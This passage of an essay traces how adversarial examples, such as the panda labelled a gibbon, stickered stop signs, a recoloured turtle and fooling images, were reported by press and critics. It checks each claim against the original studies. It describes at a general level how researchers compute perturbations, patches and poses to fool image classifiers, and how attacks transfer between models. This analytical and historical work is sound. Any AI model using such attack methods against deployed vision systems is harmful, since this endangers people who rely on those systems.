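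Coverage in the general press began with the fooling images, the striped and static-filled pictures by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. Clune's laboratory keeps a list, *Press Coverage*, that includes 2014 stories about these images in MIT Technology Review, Wired, The Atlantic and New Scientist. Two of the four headlines call the pictures optical illusions, which is not quite right, because an optical illusion misleads people and nobody mistakes these pictures for anything. The list covers only articles that discuss the laboratory's research or include comments from its members, so it can't show how much attention the panda got in the same months.

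Slate republished the Wired story on 6 January 2015 as *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can't Tell What's in These Simple Pictures*. The story begins by asking readers what they see in some black and yellow bars, then tells them that a leading program is more than 99% certain that the bars are a school bus. From this the writer concludes that "Computer vision and human vision are nothing alike". But the writer also points out that a school bus can look like bands of yellow and black to someone who squints, which gives some reason to doubt that conclusion.

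The story also reports that networks labelled pure static as centipedes, cheetahs and peacocks with more than 99% certainty. It does not mention that static produced this level of certainty for only 45 of the 1,000 classes. Clune told the writer that a network picks up several small cues for each object, perhaps a certain run of green and purple pixels for a peacock, and that any one cue may be enough. He also said that facial recognition relied on the same technology and had the same problem.

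Clune had presented the work a month earlier at a large machine-learning conference in Montreal. He noticed that older researchers mostly found the results understandable, even if they would not have predicted them, while people newer to the field were surprised that such powerful programs could be so plainly wrong. He attributed the difference to a "gold rush" of people who used ready-made networks without ever having built one.

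KDnuggets' *Deep Learning can be easily fooled* (2015) covered the same paper, including the attempted repair, which had only partly worked. Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* (July 2015) compared such answers to something an extraterrestrial might come up with. It called them rare but took them as a sign that people should not assume machines think as we do.

### Lipton and Goodfellow in 2015

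By then the coverage had annoyed some researchers, including Zachary Lipton, a PhD student at the University of California, San Diego. In the KDnuggets article *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, he complained that blog posts, a YouTube video and other press had amplified the findings and sometimes distorted them. He argued mainly that the reported flaws affect nearly all machine learning. In a simple statistical classifier with thousands of inputs, someone can flip the answer by pushing one input very high or very low, and a person who looks at only a few of the inputs may never notice. In a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, changing one answer can be enough to change the result. Lipton conceded that images differ somewhat because pixel values have fixed limits.

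He found the fooling images even less surprising. Recognisable pictures make up a tiny part of all possible pictures, and a fooling image only has to look like nothing recognisable, so almost all possible pictures are candidates. For nearly any classifier, someone could find an input far from all the training data that still gets a confident label. He also doubted the danger of altered images, because an attacker needs access to the model to compute them. A spammer can see which emails Google's filter stops but is unlikely to get the filter itself.

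Lipton thought the findings would shock only someone who expected these networks to show "human-like cognition". He meant this as a defence of deep learning against its critics. Two years later, critics used the panda picture to make much the same point, that these networks lack human-like cognition.

Goodfellow and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, joined the discussion in the comments under Lipton's post. The site's editor then asked Goodfellow to expand his remarks into an article. In it, he wrote that these mistakes "have captured the public imagination" and corrected eight misconceptions.

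He agreed with Lipton that deep learning is not unusually vulnerable. His team had made adversarial examples for every kind of model they had tested, including nearest neighbour, which simply copies the label of the most similar stored example. He also agreed that such inputs are very unlikely to occur naturally. He thought they mattered anyway, because real adversaries such as spammers exist and because training on adversarial examples makes a model more accurate on ordinary ones. As evidence, he said this training had improved the best result on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The panda paper is more cautious. Its error rate of 0.782% was the lowest reported for the version of the test it used, but the team called it statistically indistinguishable from an earlier 0.79%.

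Goodfellow directly contradicted Lipton on whether an attacker needs access to the model. He wrote that an attacker can compute the examples on their own model and use them against one they have never seen. He was right that an attacker does not always need the target's weights, but later tests on commercial cars showed that the method is much less dependable than he implied in his short correction.

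Three of the corrections concern what causes adversarial examples and how to defend against them. The first repeated the panda paper's explanation, which attributes the problem to the models' linearity. In the second, he reported that the usual remedies for overconfident models had failed, including averaging several models and averaging several glimpses of the same image. In the third, he argued that refusing to process a suspicious input is not an adequate defense, because a spammer gains something whenever a system refuses to decide, and because people classify these inputs correctly with ease.

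He also denied that adversarial examples sit in small pockets that are hard to find, citing a network that had confidently labelled about 70% of random noise samples as horses. This is weak evidence for that point because, by the definitions in his article, noise with a confident label is a "rubbish class example", a category that includes the fooling images. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common wrong labels are close to a real photograph.

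The last misconception was that nobody knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes, the question Bi had raised. Goodfellow answered that if it did, the pictures that fool machines would be optical illusions for us, because adversarial examples carry over between models. Within three years he co-wrote a paper that complicated this answer. MIT Technology Review's *Human brains and AIs can be hacked with these weird tweaked photos* (2018) illustrated the paper's findings with a picture of a cat altered to look like a dog.

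### The panda in essays and talks

In 2016 Filip Piekniewski, a researcher working on a different approach to machine vision, made his own adversarial examples with the classifier VGG-16 and published them in an essay, *Adversarial red flag*. Security experts had treated adversarial examples as a threat, but he thought this was only a small part of the problem and that the examples revealed how rudimentary the networks' perception was. In his view the networks responded to disconnected textures and did not take into account how the parts of a scene fit together, light and shadow, or three-dimensional shape. He thought this might be good enough for sorting a photo library, but not for a self-driving car, which could not be allowed to mistake a pattern of dust on the windscreen for an Indian elephant.

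Piekniewski's pictures show that VGG-16 is easy to fool, but not why. The claim about textures was a hypothesis, and the pictures were not a test of it, although later researchers did test it. The dust is also a poor example, because he computed his patterns to cause errors and dust isn't aimed at anything. He told his readers that he and some colleagues had proposed an alternative, a system in which signals also run backwards, and hoped to convert as many people as possible.

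DARPA, the American military's research agency, used the panda for a related purpose. In 2016 its director, Arati Prabhakar, showed an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, a photograph of a baby holding a toothbrush, which a program had identified as a baseball bat. According to C4ISRNET's *DARPA works to ensure man can trust machine* (2017), she said that the best systems beat people on average but are sometimes "wrong in ways that no human would ever be wrong". The same error appears in Prabhakar's *Powerful But Limited*, a set of slides that divides AI into three waves: rules written by hand, statistical learning, and a future kind that would adapt to context. The slides do not include the panda, but beside the baby they show a road worker in an orange vest whom the program had described correctly.

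The panda had reached the public by 2017, when John Launchbury, who ran DARPA's Information Innovation Office, used it in his three-waves video talk. Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reposted the video on 22 February, and Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) printed the text in March. Launchbury called statistical learning systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". He illustrated this with the toothbrush, the panda, and then Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to be offensive. He explained the panda without a formula, saying that an engineer had worked backwards through the system's calculations to design a distortion, and that the system then labelled the picture a gibbon with 99% confidence.

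The three failures were of different kinds. The captioning program made its mistake unprompted, Goodfellow's team computed the distortion of the panda from the network's weights, and Tay repeated what people had sent it. Only the toothbrush example bears directly on Launchbury's phrase, because it shows a system that is usually right going wrong on an ordinary picture. He concluded from all three that the field needed a third wave of research, of the kind DARPA funded.

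On 28 February 2017 the blog post *When DNNs go wrong* showed the panda, then the altered copy with the remark that "this is obviously a gibbon". It gave the network's confidence in the original image as 59.7%, but the paper gives 57.7%. This harmless slip suggests that writers copied the example from one another by hand.

The panda appeared in *The limitations of deep learning* (Chollet, 2017), a widely read blog post published on 17 July and taken from a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Its author, François Chollet, was the Google engineer behind Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks. He warned readers about their tendency to attribute minds to things. When a model captions pictures well, people assume that it understands them, and are then surprised when a slightly unusual picture produces an absurd caption. Adversarial examples were his main illustration.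 He concluded that these models do not understand what they are given, "at least not in any human sense".

Chollet supported that conclusion by arguing that human understanding rests on the experience of having a body, that models have no such experience, and that training only teaches them to match inputs to outputs on a particular set of examples. The panda illustrates the difference between the two kinds of "seeing", but the argument doesn't depend on it. Chollet also wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into a working codebase. Models built on deep learning have since learned to write a good deal of working software from descriptions.

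His account of the attack is slightly wrong. He wrote that someone added a "gibbon" gradient to the photograph, but nobody had chosen "gibbon" as a target.

### Stop signs, turtles and a crash that never happened

Journalists had a more alarming example from August 2017, when the stop-sign paper appeared. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) showed the panda first, as the kind of adversarial image its readers were used to, and then the signs. It opened with the claim that a little spray paint or some stickers had fooled a classifier 100% of the time. Eykholt's team had used printed posters and stickers, not spray paint, and the article later gave their result for the graffiti stickers, which made the classifier misread the sign in 73.33% of the pictures.

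The article was otherwise fair. It reported that the classifier had learned from only about 4,500 signs, that real cars probably had a better one, and that a car could check its camera against a map of sign locations. But it wrongly explained "white box" access as the ability to feed in pictures and see the output, as a car's owner could. The team had worked from the classifier's internal weights, which an owner would not normally have, so the article made the attack look easier than it was.

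In December 2017, a Wired report excerpted in Slashdot's *Researchers Fooled a Google AI Into Thinking a Rifle Was a Helicopter* mentioned the turtle alongside the panda and the stop sign in one paragraph, and called adversarial examples "hallucinations for algorithms". That week's news was that an MIT team had fooled an image-recognition service that Google sold to customers.

The readers' comments on Slashdot anticipated much of the later argument. One pointed out that vandals had always been able to steal or swap road signs but seldom did. Another proposed giving every car a database of signs, and several compared the errors to human illusions or to drivers who misread signs. Another observed that any ten-year-old knows a stop sign is a red octagon, and concluded that Google's program was not thinking and so was not an AI. The claim that the program doesn't think is not in the Wired excerpt,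 so the reader seems to have drawn it from the examples alone.

Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* paired the example of a program that mistook a banana for a toaster with the news that software from Microsoft and Alibaba had beaten people at a reading test. The program made this mistake because the researchers had put the toaster patch described earlier next to the banana. In February 2019, DARPA (2019) quoted its program manager Hava Siegelmann as saying that the field had "rushed ahead, paying little attention to vulnerabilities".

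By the middle of that year, the pictures were so familiar that Netherlands eScience Center's *Why adversarial examples are not scary…but are most likely useful* called them "Every skeptic's favorite example". The article argued that a network must always give some answer, so odd answers to odd inputs are unsurprising, and that a vandal who wanted to crash a self-driving car would find an easier way than computing stickers. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about crime, but it does not address whether networks understand images, and the article accepted that such pictures show that networks do not yet see as people do.

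Later in 2019 the journal Nature published a feature by the journalist Douglas Heaven, which Portside reprinted as *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*. In the first paragraph a self-driving car reaches a stop sign, accelerates into a busy junction and causes an accident, and investigators find four small rectangles stuck to the sign. Heaven begins the second paragraph, "Such an event hasn't actually happened", but readers may remember the crash and forget the correction. The scene also goes well beyond what the experiment, which used cropped pictures of signs, had shown.

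The rest of the feature relies less on computed attacks than its opening suggests. Heaven reported that good classifiers could fail when an object in a picture was rotated, and that they could also misread unaltered photographs, as when one classifier labelled a mushroom a pretzel. Chollet told him that there were "no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks". Bengio said that the networks lack a model of what matters, whereas people still see a lion in the doctored picture because they know about ears, tails and manes. The psychologist Gary Marcus recommended combining deep learning with hand-written rules, and Heaven noted that Marcus had just co-founded a company to do so. In the same year, Marcus and Ernest Davis included the pictures in a book for general readers, as did Melanie Mitchell in hers.

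### Why these pictures spread

Readers can check the panda example without knowing anything about machine learning, because they can see a panda in both of the side-by-side photographs and the wrong label printed underneath. Goodfellow's logistic regression on 3s and 7s is arguably better evidence that the problem is general, but its picture of smudged digits is dull and needs a paragraph of explanation.

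The high confidence scores also helped the pictures reach the public. A program that mistakes a panda for a gibbon with 99% confidence looks more foolish than one that does so with 30% confidence. Both Wired and Launchbury described confidence as certainty. This is a natural way to speak, but it makes the score, which is a share of a fixed total divided among the possible labels, sound like a considered judgement.

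The timing mattered too. Goodfellow remarked that until recently nearly any input could fool an object-recognition program, and people "were more surprised when object recognition worked than when it didn't". A panda labelled a gibbon would hardly have been news in 2005. By 2015 newspapers were reporting that machines could match people at recognising objects, and the panda was a quick rebuttal. Anyone could also make more such pictures, since code was available online. Piekniewski needed only a standard classifier and some blog posts to follow.

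The same pictures could also support different arguments. Piekniewski used them to promote a different kind of network, Launchbury to call for a new wave of research, and Chollet to warn against mistaking skill for understanding.

Mistakes in the captions were hard to spot because the two pandas looked identical. Both Heaven and the eScience Center's author wrote that researchers had changed a few pixels, but the perturbations were faint changes spread across the whole picture. Heaven also credited Szegedy's team with turning a lion into a library, although the label in their published figure was "ostrich". The lion and the library come from the abstract of Nguyen and colleagues, who used them as an example of what Szegedy's team had shown was possible. The eScience Center's author replaced the gibbon with a cat and told readers this was because cats are cuter.

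## What did the critics say the pictures prove, and did they report them correctly?

In 2018 and 2019 Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, used the pictures in arguments about what AI lacks. Both were replying to confident claims. Mitchell's slides for a talk, *Artificial Intelligence and the Barrier of Meaning*, quote the Google executive John Giannandrea on the company's photo service: "It's actually understanding what's in the picture." Marcus's January 2018 paper, *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, quotes Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, who had written that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second.

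Marcus and Mitchell agree that such claims go too far, but they put the pictures to different uses.

### Marcus: answers that often cannot be trusted

Marcus raises ten concerns about deep learning, and most of the pictures appear under the ninth, which is that deep learning works well as an approximation but its answers "often cannot be fully trusted". He compares the method to a power screwdriver, useful but only one tool among many, and does not want researchers to abandon it. The people he thanks for comments include Chollet, whose blog post had used the panda a few months earlier, and Lipton, who in 2015 had defended deep learning against press reports of its flaws.

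Marcus briefly mentions a series of errors as evidence. Deep learning systems had mistaken yellow and black stripes for school buses, sticker-covered parking signs for well-stocked refrigerators, "lightly defaced" stop signs for speed limit signs, and 3D-printed turtles for rifles. British police had software that confused nudes with sand dunes. He also refers back to an experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang inserted irrelevant sentences into short passages given to question-answering programs. In a passage about the Super Bowl, the insertion described a made-up "Champ Bowl". Average accuracy across 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%. Marcus concludes that these systems are good at a large part of a task and yet "easily fooled".

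He reports the labels correctly. "Lightly defaced" suits the stickers on the stop signs, though not the posters that covered a whole sign, and he does not claim that a car misread a sign. But he leaves out the conditions. Researchers chose the labels "rifle" and "Speed Limit 45" in advance, had full access to the classifiers, and cropped the road signs by hand. He also does not mention that Lu and colleagues showed the altered signs to two standard detectors in 2017, and that both still found them. Specialists did tell their readers about the detectors. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), which proposes putting a sticker on the camera instead of the object, gives the stop-sign result and the detector result in consecutive sentences.

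The list also mixes attacks with ordinary mistakes. Researchers designed the stripes, the stop signs and the turtle to fool a network, but nobody was trying to fool the police software or the program that saw a refrigerator.

### The parking sign and the refrigerator

Marcus's source for the refrigerator is *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014), which describes a Google program that writes a sentence about a photograph. A network of the kind used for classification first turns the photograph into a row of numbers. A second network writes the sentence one word at a time, giving every word in its vocabulary a probability based on the picture and the words so far. At each step the program keeps the 20 most probable partial sentences, and it outputs the best complete one. It learned from photographs that people had described, usually in five sentences each. The collection the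 team used most, MSCOCO, has 82,783 training photographs.

The team ran the program on test photographs and paid people to rate the captions from 1, for a caption unrelated to the picture, to 4, for one without errors. They then published a selection of captions grouped by rating, and the refrigerator caption presumably came from the bottom group. The experiment involved no attacker, perturbation or chosen label, and the stickers were not put on the sign to fool the program. The photograph reached the public because the program's makers chose to show some of its failures.

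Marcus says the mistake came from "a captioning system that otherwise seems impressive", so he did not misreport it. But his next sentence is about stop signs with stickers on them, and a reader could easily assume that the parking sign was the same kind of trick.

The parking sign is better evidence for his purposes than the stop sign, because it shows a program going badly wrong on a photograph that nobody had prepared. Vinyals and colleagues report that 80% of the program's best captions appeared word for word in its training set, which helps explain how this could happen. The program was mostly choosing among stock sentences, and one about a full refrigerator may have come out as the most probable for a sign covered in stickers.

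The program also looked better on automatic tests than to people. A common measure, BLEU-4, counts how many runs of up to four words a caption shares with captions written by people. On MSCOCO the program scored 27.7 and human captions scored 21.7. On a different collection, Flickr8k, human raters gave the program's captions an average of 2.37 out of 4 and captions written by people 3.89. Vinyals and colleagues concluded that the field needed better measures. Anyone who had seen only the BLEU-4 scores would have trusted the program too much, which is what Marcus was warning about.

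### No robust defence

At the end of the passage, Marcus writes that Szegedy's team "perhaps" first noted that deep learning systems can be spoofed. The hedge is sensible, since Biggio's group had published attacks on neural networks a few months before. Marcus adds, "Four years later, despite much active research, no robust solution has been found."

This was correct when he wrote it. Adversarial training and the other defences of the time gave only partial protection, and the best of them tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary pictures.

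In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince pointed out that a neural network trained to form past tenses had turned "mail" into "membled". Marcus cites this in a footnote and remarks that children rarely if ever make such mistakes. The network had received an ordinary verb, so its mistake resembles the refrigerator error, not the turtle error.

Marcus makes his claim about understanding elsewhere in the paper, with different evidence. DeepMind had built a system that learned to play Atari games, and a widely shared video presented it as having realised that it could win the brick-breaking game Breakout by digging a tunnel through the wall. Marcus replies that the system "doesn't really understand what a tunnel, or what a wall is". His evidence is that a more advanced successor failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle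 of the screen. He borrows the term "overattribution" from the study of animal behaviour for crediting a creature with a concept when a simpler habit would explain what it does. His case against machine understanding therefore rests mainly on games, and flaws in the turtle or stop sign evidence would only slightly weaken it.

### Failure outside the training data

Marcus's explanation for the pictures goes back to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small neural networks to repeat a number, using only even numbers. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input and one output for each digit, so 7 would switch on the inputs for 4, 2 and 1. The networks repeated the even numbers, including some they had not been trained on, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, they answered 14.

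The last binary digit causes this. It is 0 in every even number, so its input was always off during training. The usual training method changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights attached to this input never changed. Meanwhile, the output for the same digit learned to stay off. A network that copies every digit except the last and always sets the last to 0 gets every training example right, so nothing in the training data could have corrected it. Marcus contrasts this with people, who readily extend a rule to a new word the first time they hear it.

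He argues that networks can fill in gaps inside the "training space", his term for the region that the training examples cover, but cannot reach beyond it. He suggests that many of their problems, including the ease of fooling them, extend from this limit. Networks do well close to their core training data, he says, but "start to break down on cases further out in the periphery".

This fits the fooling images, which look like nothing in the training set. Lipton gave much the same explanation in 2015, but as a reason not to be shocked by them. The explanation fits the panda less obviously. Marcus doesn't include the panda in his list, and a photograph whose pixel values change by less than the smallest step an image file can record is hardly on the periphery of the training data.

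Even on a more generous reading, Marcus's account doesn't by itself explain why a computed change does so much more damage than random noise. On this reading, 15 lies outside the training space, although it differs from 14 by only one binary digit, because that digit never varied in training. In the same way, two ordinary photographs of pandas never differ by exactly the pattern that Goodfellow's team computed. But they never differ by a particular pattern of random static either, and static of the same strength rarely changes a classifier's answer. When Szegedy's team tested handwritten digits, heavy random noise did far less damage than a much fainter computed change, although both sets of altered images were outside the training data.

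### The one-second test

Marcus returns to the pictures in a section on the risks of hype. He feared that if driverless cars and other products disappointed, AI could go through another "winter" like the one in the 1970s, when funding collapsed after a critical report. Machines, he writes, cannot do many things that people do in a second, and he gives two examples: "No healthy human being would ever mistake a turtle for a rifle", or a parking sign for a refrigerator. (The collapse did not follow, and investment in deep learning has grown enormously since.)

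The turtle is weaker evidence against Ng's claim about one-second tasks than it looks. The classifier recognised the turtle every time when its surface was unaltered, and failed only when researchers had recoloured the surface to fool it. Ng said nothing about tasks in which an opponent controls the input. The parking sign described as a refrigerator is a direct counterexample, because a person can describe that photograph in about a second and nobody had altered it to fool the system.

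Marcus's paper quickly drew academic replies. *Solutions to problems with deep learning* (2018), from the same month, answers his concerns with remedies from a rival approach, the "SP theory of intelligence", and its computer model. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey from July, calls his paper "an important review" and lists seven of the limitations in it, including the need for more data and the inability to tell causes from correlations. The list omits his concern about trust, where the turtle and the stop sign appear. The survey separately treats fooled networks as a limitation, citing Nguyen and colleagues. Specialists already had the experimental papers, so they learned nothing new from Marcus's summary of them.

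Tsimenidis (2020) devoted a whole paper, *Limitations of Deep Neural Networks*, to Marcus's core ideas nearly three years after they appeared. He worried that success had "intoxicated the research community", and he hoped to clear up what he called metaphysical misconceptions that many researchers held about deep networks.

### Mitchell: the barrier of meaning

Mitchell's essay appeared in the New York Times on 5 November 2018, and the journal Information reprinted it with references three months later. The title of the reprint, *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (Mitchell, 2019), comes from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered in the 1980s whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". Mitchell holds that it had not, and that AI systems lacked the ability to understand the situations we experience, which she calls the essence of human intelligence.

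She begins with mistakes that happen without an attacker. Her phone had transcribed "The bareheaded man needed a hat" as being about a "bear headed man". Google Translate had mistaken a pig's pen for a writing pen. Object-recognition programs could go wrong under unusual lighting, and when researchers pasted a small elephant into a picture of a living room, programs began to mislabel other things in the room. Game-playing programs with superhuman skill failed if someone changed the screen's background colour.

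She turns to adversarial examples only after this, calling them "even more worrisome" because a malevolent hacker can produce them on purpose. She carefully defines them as specific changes to images, sound or text that are "imperceptible or irrelevant to humans" and cause a program to make potentially catastrophic errors. The word "irrelevant" is useful because it lets the definition include visible changes, such as stickers on a stop sign.

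She treats machines' lack of understanding as the cause of their errors, rather than inferring it from the panda. She writes that "anyone who works with AI systems" already knows that they don't understand their inputs in any humanlike way, and that this lack of understanding makes the programs "susceptible to unexpected errors and undetectable attacks". In the essay the pictures "illustrate" the barrier, and the evidence of unreliability as a whole "underscores" it. Both verbs are modest, and the main claim rests on the judgement of people in the field.

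Marcus and Mitchell therefore explain the same failures differently. Marcus attributes them to the training data. He writes that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but adds that data are never infinite. Mitchell attributes them to a lack of common sense and of the ability to form abstract concepts and make analogies, and she doubts that bigger networks and more data will provide these. If she is right, a classifier trained on vastly more photographs should remain open to attack. On Marcus's account, it should improve where the new photographs cover cases it used to get wrong, and keep failing elsewhere.

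They also draw different practical lessons. Marcus worries that the answers are unreliable and that disappointed investors may turn away from the field. Mitchell most fears that people will rely on AI systems too heavily and let them act on their own too often because they do not know the systems' limits. She quotes the researcher Pedro Domingos, who wrote that computers are "too stupid" and have already taken over the world.

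### The yield sign

Mitchell's essay contains one clear error about the pictures. Citing the paper by Eykholt and colleagues, she writes that hackers could, in principle, put inconspicuous stickers on a stop sign and "make a self-driving car's vision system mistake it as a yield sign".

The wrong label the team aimed for in that paper was a speed limit, "Speed Limit 45" with the classifier trained on American signs and "Speed Limit 80" with the one trained on German signs. "Yield" also appears in their results, but they weren't aiming for it. It was the classifier's top answer for one of the 15 photographs of the stop sign with graffiti stickers, with a confidence of 21% against 20% for "Stop". That photograph was taken from five feet away at an angle of 45 degrees. "Yield" was the second answer for two other photographs of the same sign, and it was never among the top two for the stop signs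 with a poster or abstract-art stickers.

Her slides show that she knew the paper better than this suggests. Under a photograph of the sign, she gives the target as "Speed Limit 80", which is correct for the classifier trained on German signs. The mistake also makes the attack sound milder than it was, because a car that reads a stop sign as a yield sign should at least slow down.

Her mention of a self-driving car matters more, because it presents a laboratory result as a fault in a product. Eykholt's team attacked their own classifiers and did not test a car's vision system. The slides have the same problem, because they show the stop sign under the heading "Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems".

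The researchers had encouraged this reading. Eykholt and colleagues wrote that patterns like theirs could have "severe consequences for autonomous driving systems", and that an attack which passed both their lab test and their drive-by test was "likely to be successful in commonly experienced physical conditions for cars". Anish Athalye, who worked on the turtle, described to Scientific American a sign that looks like a speed limit to a person while "your self-driving car thinks it's something completely different". What Mitchell wrote more or less matches what the researchers said their work meant.

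She could also have made a stronger claim that was true, that researchers had hidden a stop sign from a standard detector. By November 2018 two groups had fooled detectors, one of them during a long drive towards the sign, so the claim would not have depended on cropped images or an imaginary car. A year later, researchers reported what was, to their knowledge, the first attack on a production car.

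Other parts of the sentence are accurate. "In principle" is a fair hedge for white-box attacks on research models. "Inconspicuous" may seem odd for black and white blocks on a red sign, but the researchers themselves called their pattern "visible, but inconspicuous" because it resembled graffiti. "Undetectable", which Mitchell uses a little later for attacks in general, is an overstatement. It fits the panda, but anyone can see the toaster patch or the altered signs that fooled detectors.

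### A claim in the newspaper, a question at the workshop

A few weeks before the essay appeared, Mitchell had put its central claim to other researchers as an open question. In October 2018 she held a three-day workshop at the Santa Fe Institute with the computer scientist Barbara Grosz and with Dawn Song, who co-wrote the stop-sign paper. It was for thirty people from AI, psychology, animal behaviour, philosophy and other fields. *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) prints the questions that the organisers sent out in advance. One was whether a lack of understanding makes AI systems susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether anyone could defend against such attacks without giving the systems humanlike understanding.

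The participants all shared the intuition that AI systems lack humanlike understanding and that this limits how general and robust they are. But they found "understanding" too poorly defined to settle much. Instead of a definition, they drew up a list of things that go with understanding in people and other animals:

- inborn knowledge of how objects behave;
- the ability to carry an idea over to a new situation;
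- models of cause and effect;
- the ability to notice gaps in one's own knowledge and go looking for what is missing.

Several participants thought that a body might be necessary as well, as Chollet had argued, though this remained controversial.

Mitchell's report on the workshop is more cautious than her essay. The report says that a lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits of current systems, whereas the essay had said that this lack "renders" them open to attack. Genre partly explains the difference, since a newspaper essay has little room for doubt about its main point. But someone who read only the essay would not learn that specialists, including one who had helped make the most famous adversarial example, were still discussing the causal claim.

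Within days of the essay's publication, on 6 November, a blogger reposted its paragraph on hackers under a title that covered only that topic, New Savanna's *State of the art AI systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples* (2018). Two days later, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018) called the essay "spot-on regarding the hype". The writer, who had started a doctorate near the end of an earlier AI boom, recalled the rule-based "expert systems" of that time and asked which language tasks computers really did better than people. This reader took the essay's main subject to be exaggerated promises, with adversarial examples as a side issue.

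Mitchell's slides, from about the time of her 2019 book, separate odd failures from attacks, much as the essay does. She shows mislabelled objects in strange poses under the heading "What Did My Machine Learn?" and later turns to attacks on classifiers, face recognition, medical images and cars. But the slides call Jia and Liang's inserted sentences an "attack", while the essay lists them among its examples of plain unreliability. The "attack" label is understandable because people wrote those sentences on purpose, but irrelevant sentences also appear in documents that nobody has tampered with.

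### The pictures in *Rebooting AI*

Marcus wrote his 2019 book with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Trust had been the ninth of ten concerns in Marcus's paper, but it was now the theme, as the subtitle *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust* shows. The publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *Rebooting AI*, says the way to build such AI is to give machines "common sense and deep understanding" instead of gathering ever larger collections of data. InfoQ's *Book Review* says Marcus and Davis want programs to have a large body of general knowledge about the world in symbolic form, meaning explicit statements that a program can reason with. They think the greatest danger is that AI's potential for good will go unrealised.

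Marcus and Davis put most of their pictures of mislabelled objects on pages 58 to 60 of *Rebooting AI* and used a few related pictures elsewhere. They have published a list of these with captions and sources, so readers can sort the pictures by how the errors arose.

| Page | What the picture shows | Wrong answer | How the error came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A photograph from *Show and Tell* | An implausible caption | Ordinary photograph, captioning program |
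| 58 | A turtle | Rifle | Researchers computed its surface pattern |
| 59 | A baseball | Espresso | Researchers computed its surface pattern |
| 59 | A piggy bank | Tiger cat | Researchers computed a patch of visible noise |
| 59 | A banana next to a sticker | Toaster | Researchers computed the sticker |
| 60 | An altered stop sign | Speed limit sign | Researchers computed the alteration |
| 60 | A school bus | Snowplow | The bus was in an unusual position |
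| 134 | A lake with a ripple on it | Car | The ripple happened to look like a car |

The captions name the right objects and the right labels, but "a baseball with foam" is a little misleading because it could suggest that someone had put something on the ball. The baseball comes from the same paper as the turtle, which used a method that recolours an object's surface. Marcus and Davis call the stop sign "altered" and do not mention a car. On pages 22 and 23, they show a plausible caption from the parking-sign program next to a less plausible one, which gives a fairer picture of the program than the single mention in Marcus's paper.

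They also caption the bus accurately, as "A schoolbus in an unusual position, misidentified as a snowplow". But the picture shares a page with the stop sign and follows four objects that researchers had altered, so a reader skimming the pages could well think the bus had been altered too.

### What happened to the school bus

The bus picture comes from *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018), which tested whether a classifier that recognises an object from the usual angle also recognises it from others. The researchers bought about a hundred 3D computer models of objects and kept the 30 most realistic, each from a different ImageNet category of things found in traffic. To check that the artificial pictures were good enough, they showed the classifier Inception-v3 ordinary views of the 30 objects. It gave the right label 83% of the time, compared with 77% for real ImageNet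 photographs, so poor rendering was unlikely to explain the results that followed.

The team turned and moved each object at random against a plain grey background, without changing its shape or colours. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the positions. Turning an object eight to ten degrees from a position that the classifier got right could be enough to change the answer. The classifier made similar mistakes on real photographs from the internet, including one of a school bus that had tipped over.

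The 3% figure needs careful reading, because people seldom see a bus in a randomly chosen position, and many of the positions put the object so far away that it appears small. The team calls naming an object from any arbitrary position "ill-posed", meaning that it may not always have a right answer. The classifier's median confidence was also lower for wrong labels (21%) than for right ones (41%), whereas the examples at the front of the paper include a wrong label given with 98% confidence. A photograph of an overturned bus avoids most of these objections, since any driver would recognise it.

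Whether such pictures count as adversarial examples depends on whether someone chose the object's position to fool a classifier. Alcorn and colleagues searched for positions that would produce a particular wrong label, and found one in 92% of trials for the median pairing of object and label. They call the results "adversarial poses", but also describe such errors as natural ones that occur in the real world. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, places the study on "an interesting boundary" between adversarial robustness and the ability to cope with unfamiliar data. The tipped-over bus in the photograph is a case of unfamiliar data, because nobody tipped it over to fool a classifier.

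This makes the bus the most useful picture on page 60 for a book about trust. A car is far more likely to meet an overturned vehicle than a sign with stickers computed to fool it, and a driver who trusts the car to handle one can be harmed without any attacker. Alcorn and colleagues also use language close to the critics' own. They write that networks' understanding of objects such as school buses is "quite naive", and that networks are good at classifying images but "still far from true *object recognition*".

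To try to fix the problem, Alcorn and colleagues retrained another classifier, AlexNet, on the 30 objects in random positions, and its error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven objects from the same categories that it had not trained on, its error rate was still 89.2%. The classifier had learned what the buses and trucks it trained on look like from every side, but almost none of this carried over to other buses and trucks. This fits the pattern Marcus had described in 2018, with good results inside the training data and poor ones just beyond it. As a remedy, Marcus and Davis wanted programs with common sense and knowledge in symbolic form, while Alcorn and colleagues suggested training on many more objects or, more promisingly in their view, building information about three-dimensional shape into the networks.

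## Would a person ever make the same mistakes?

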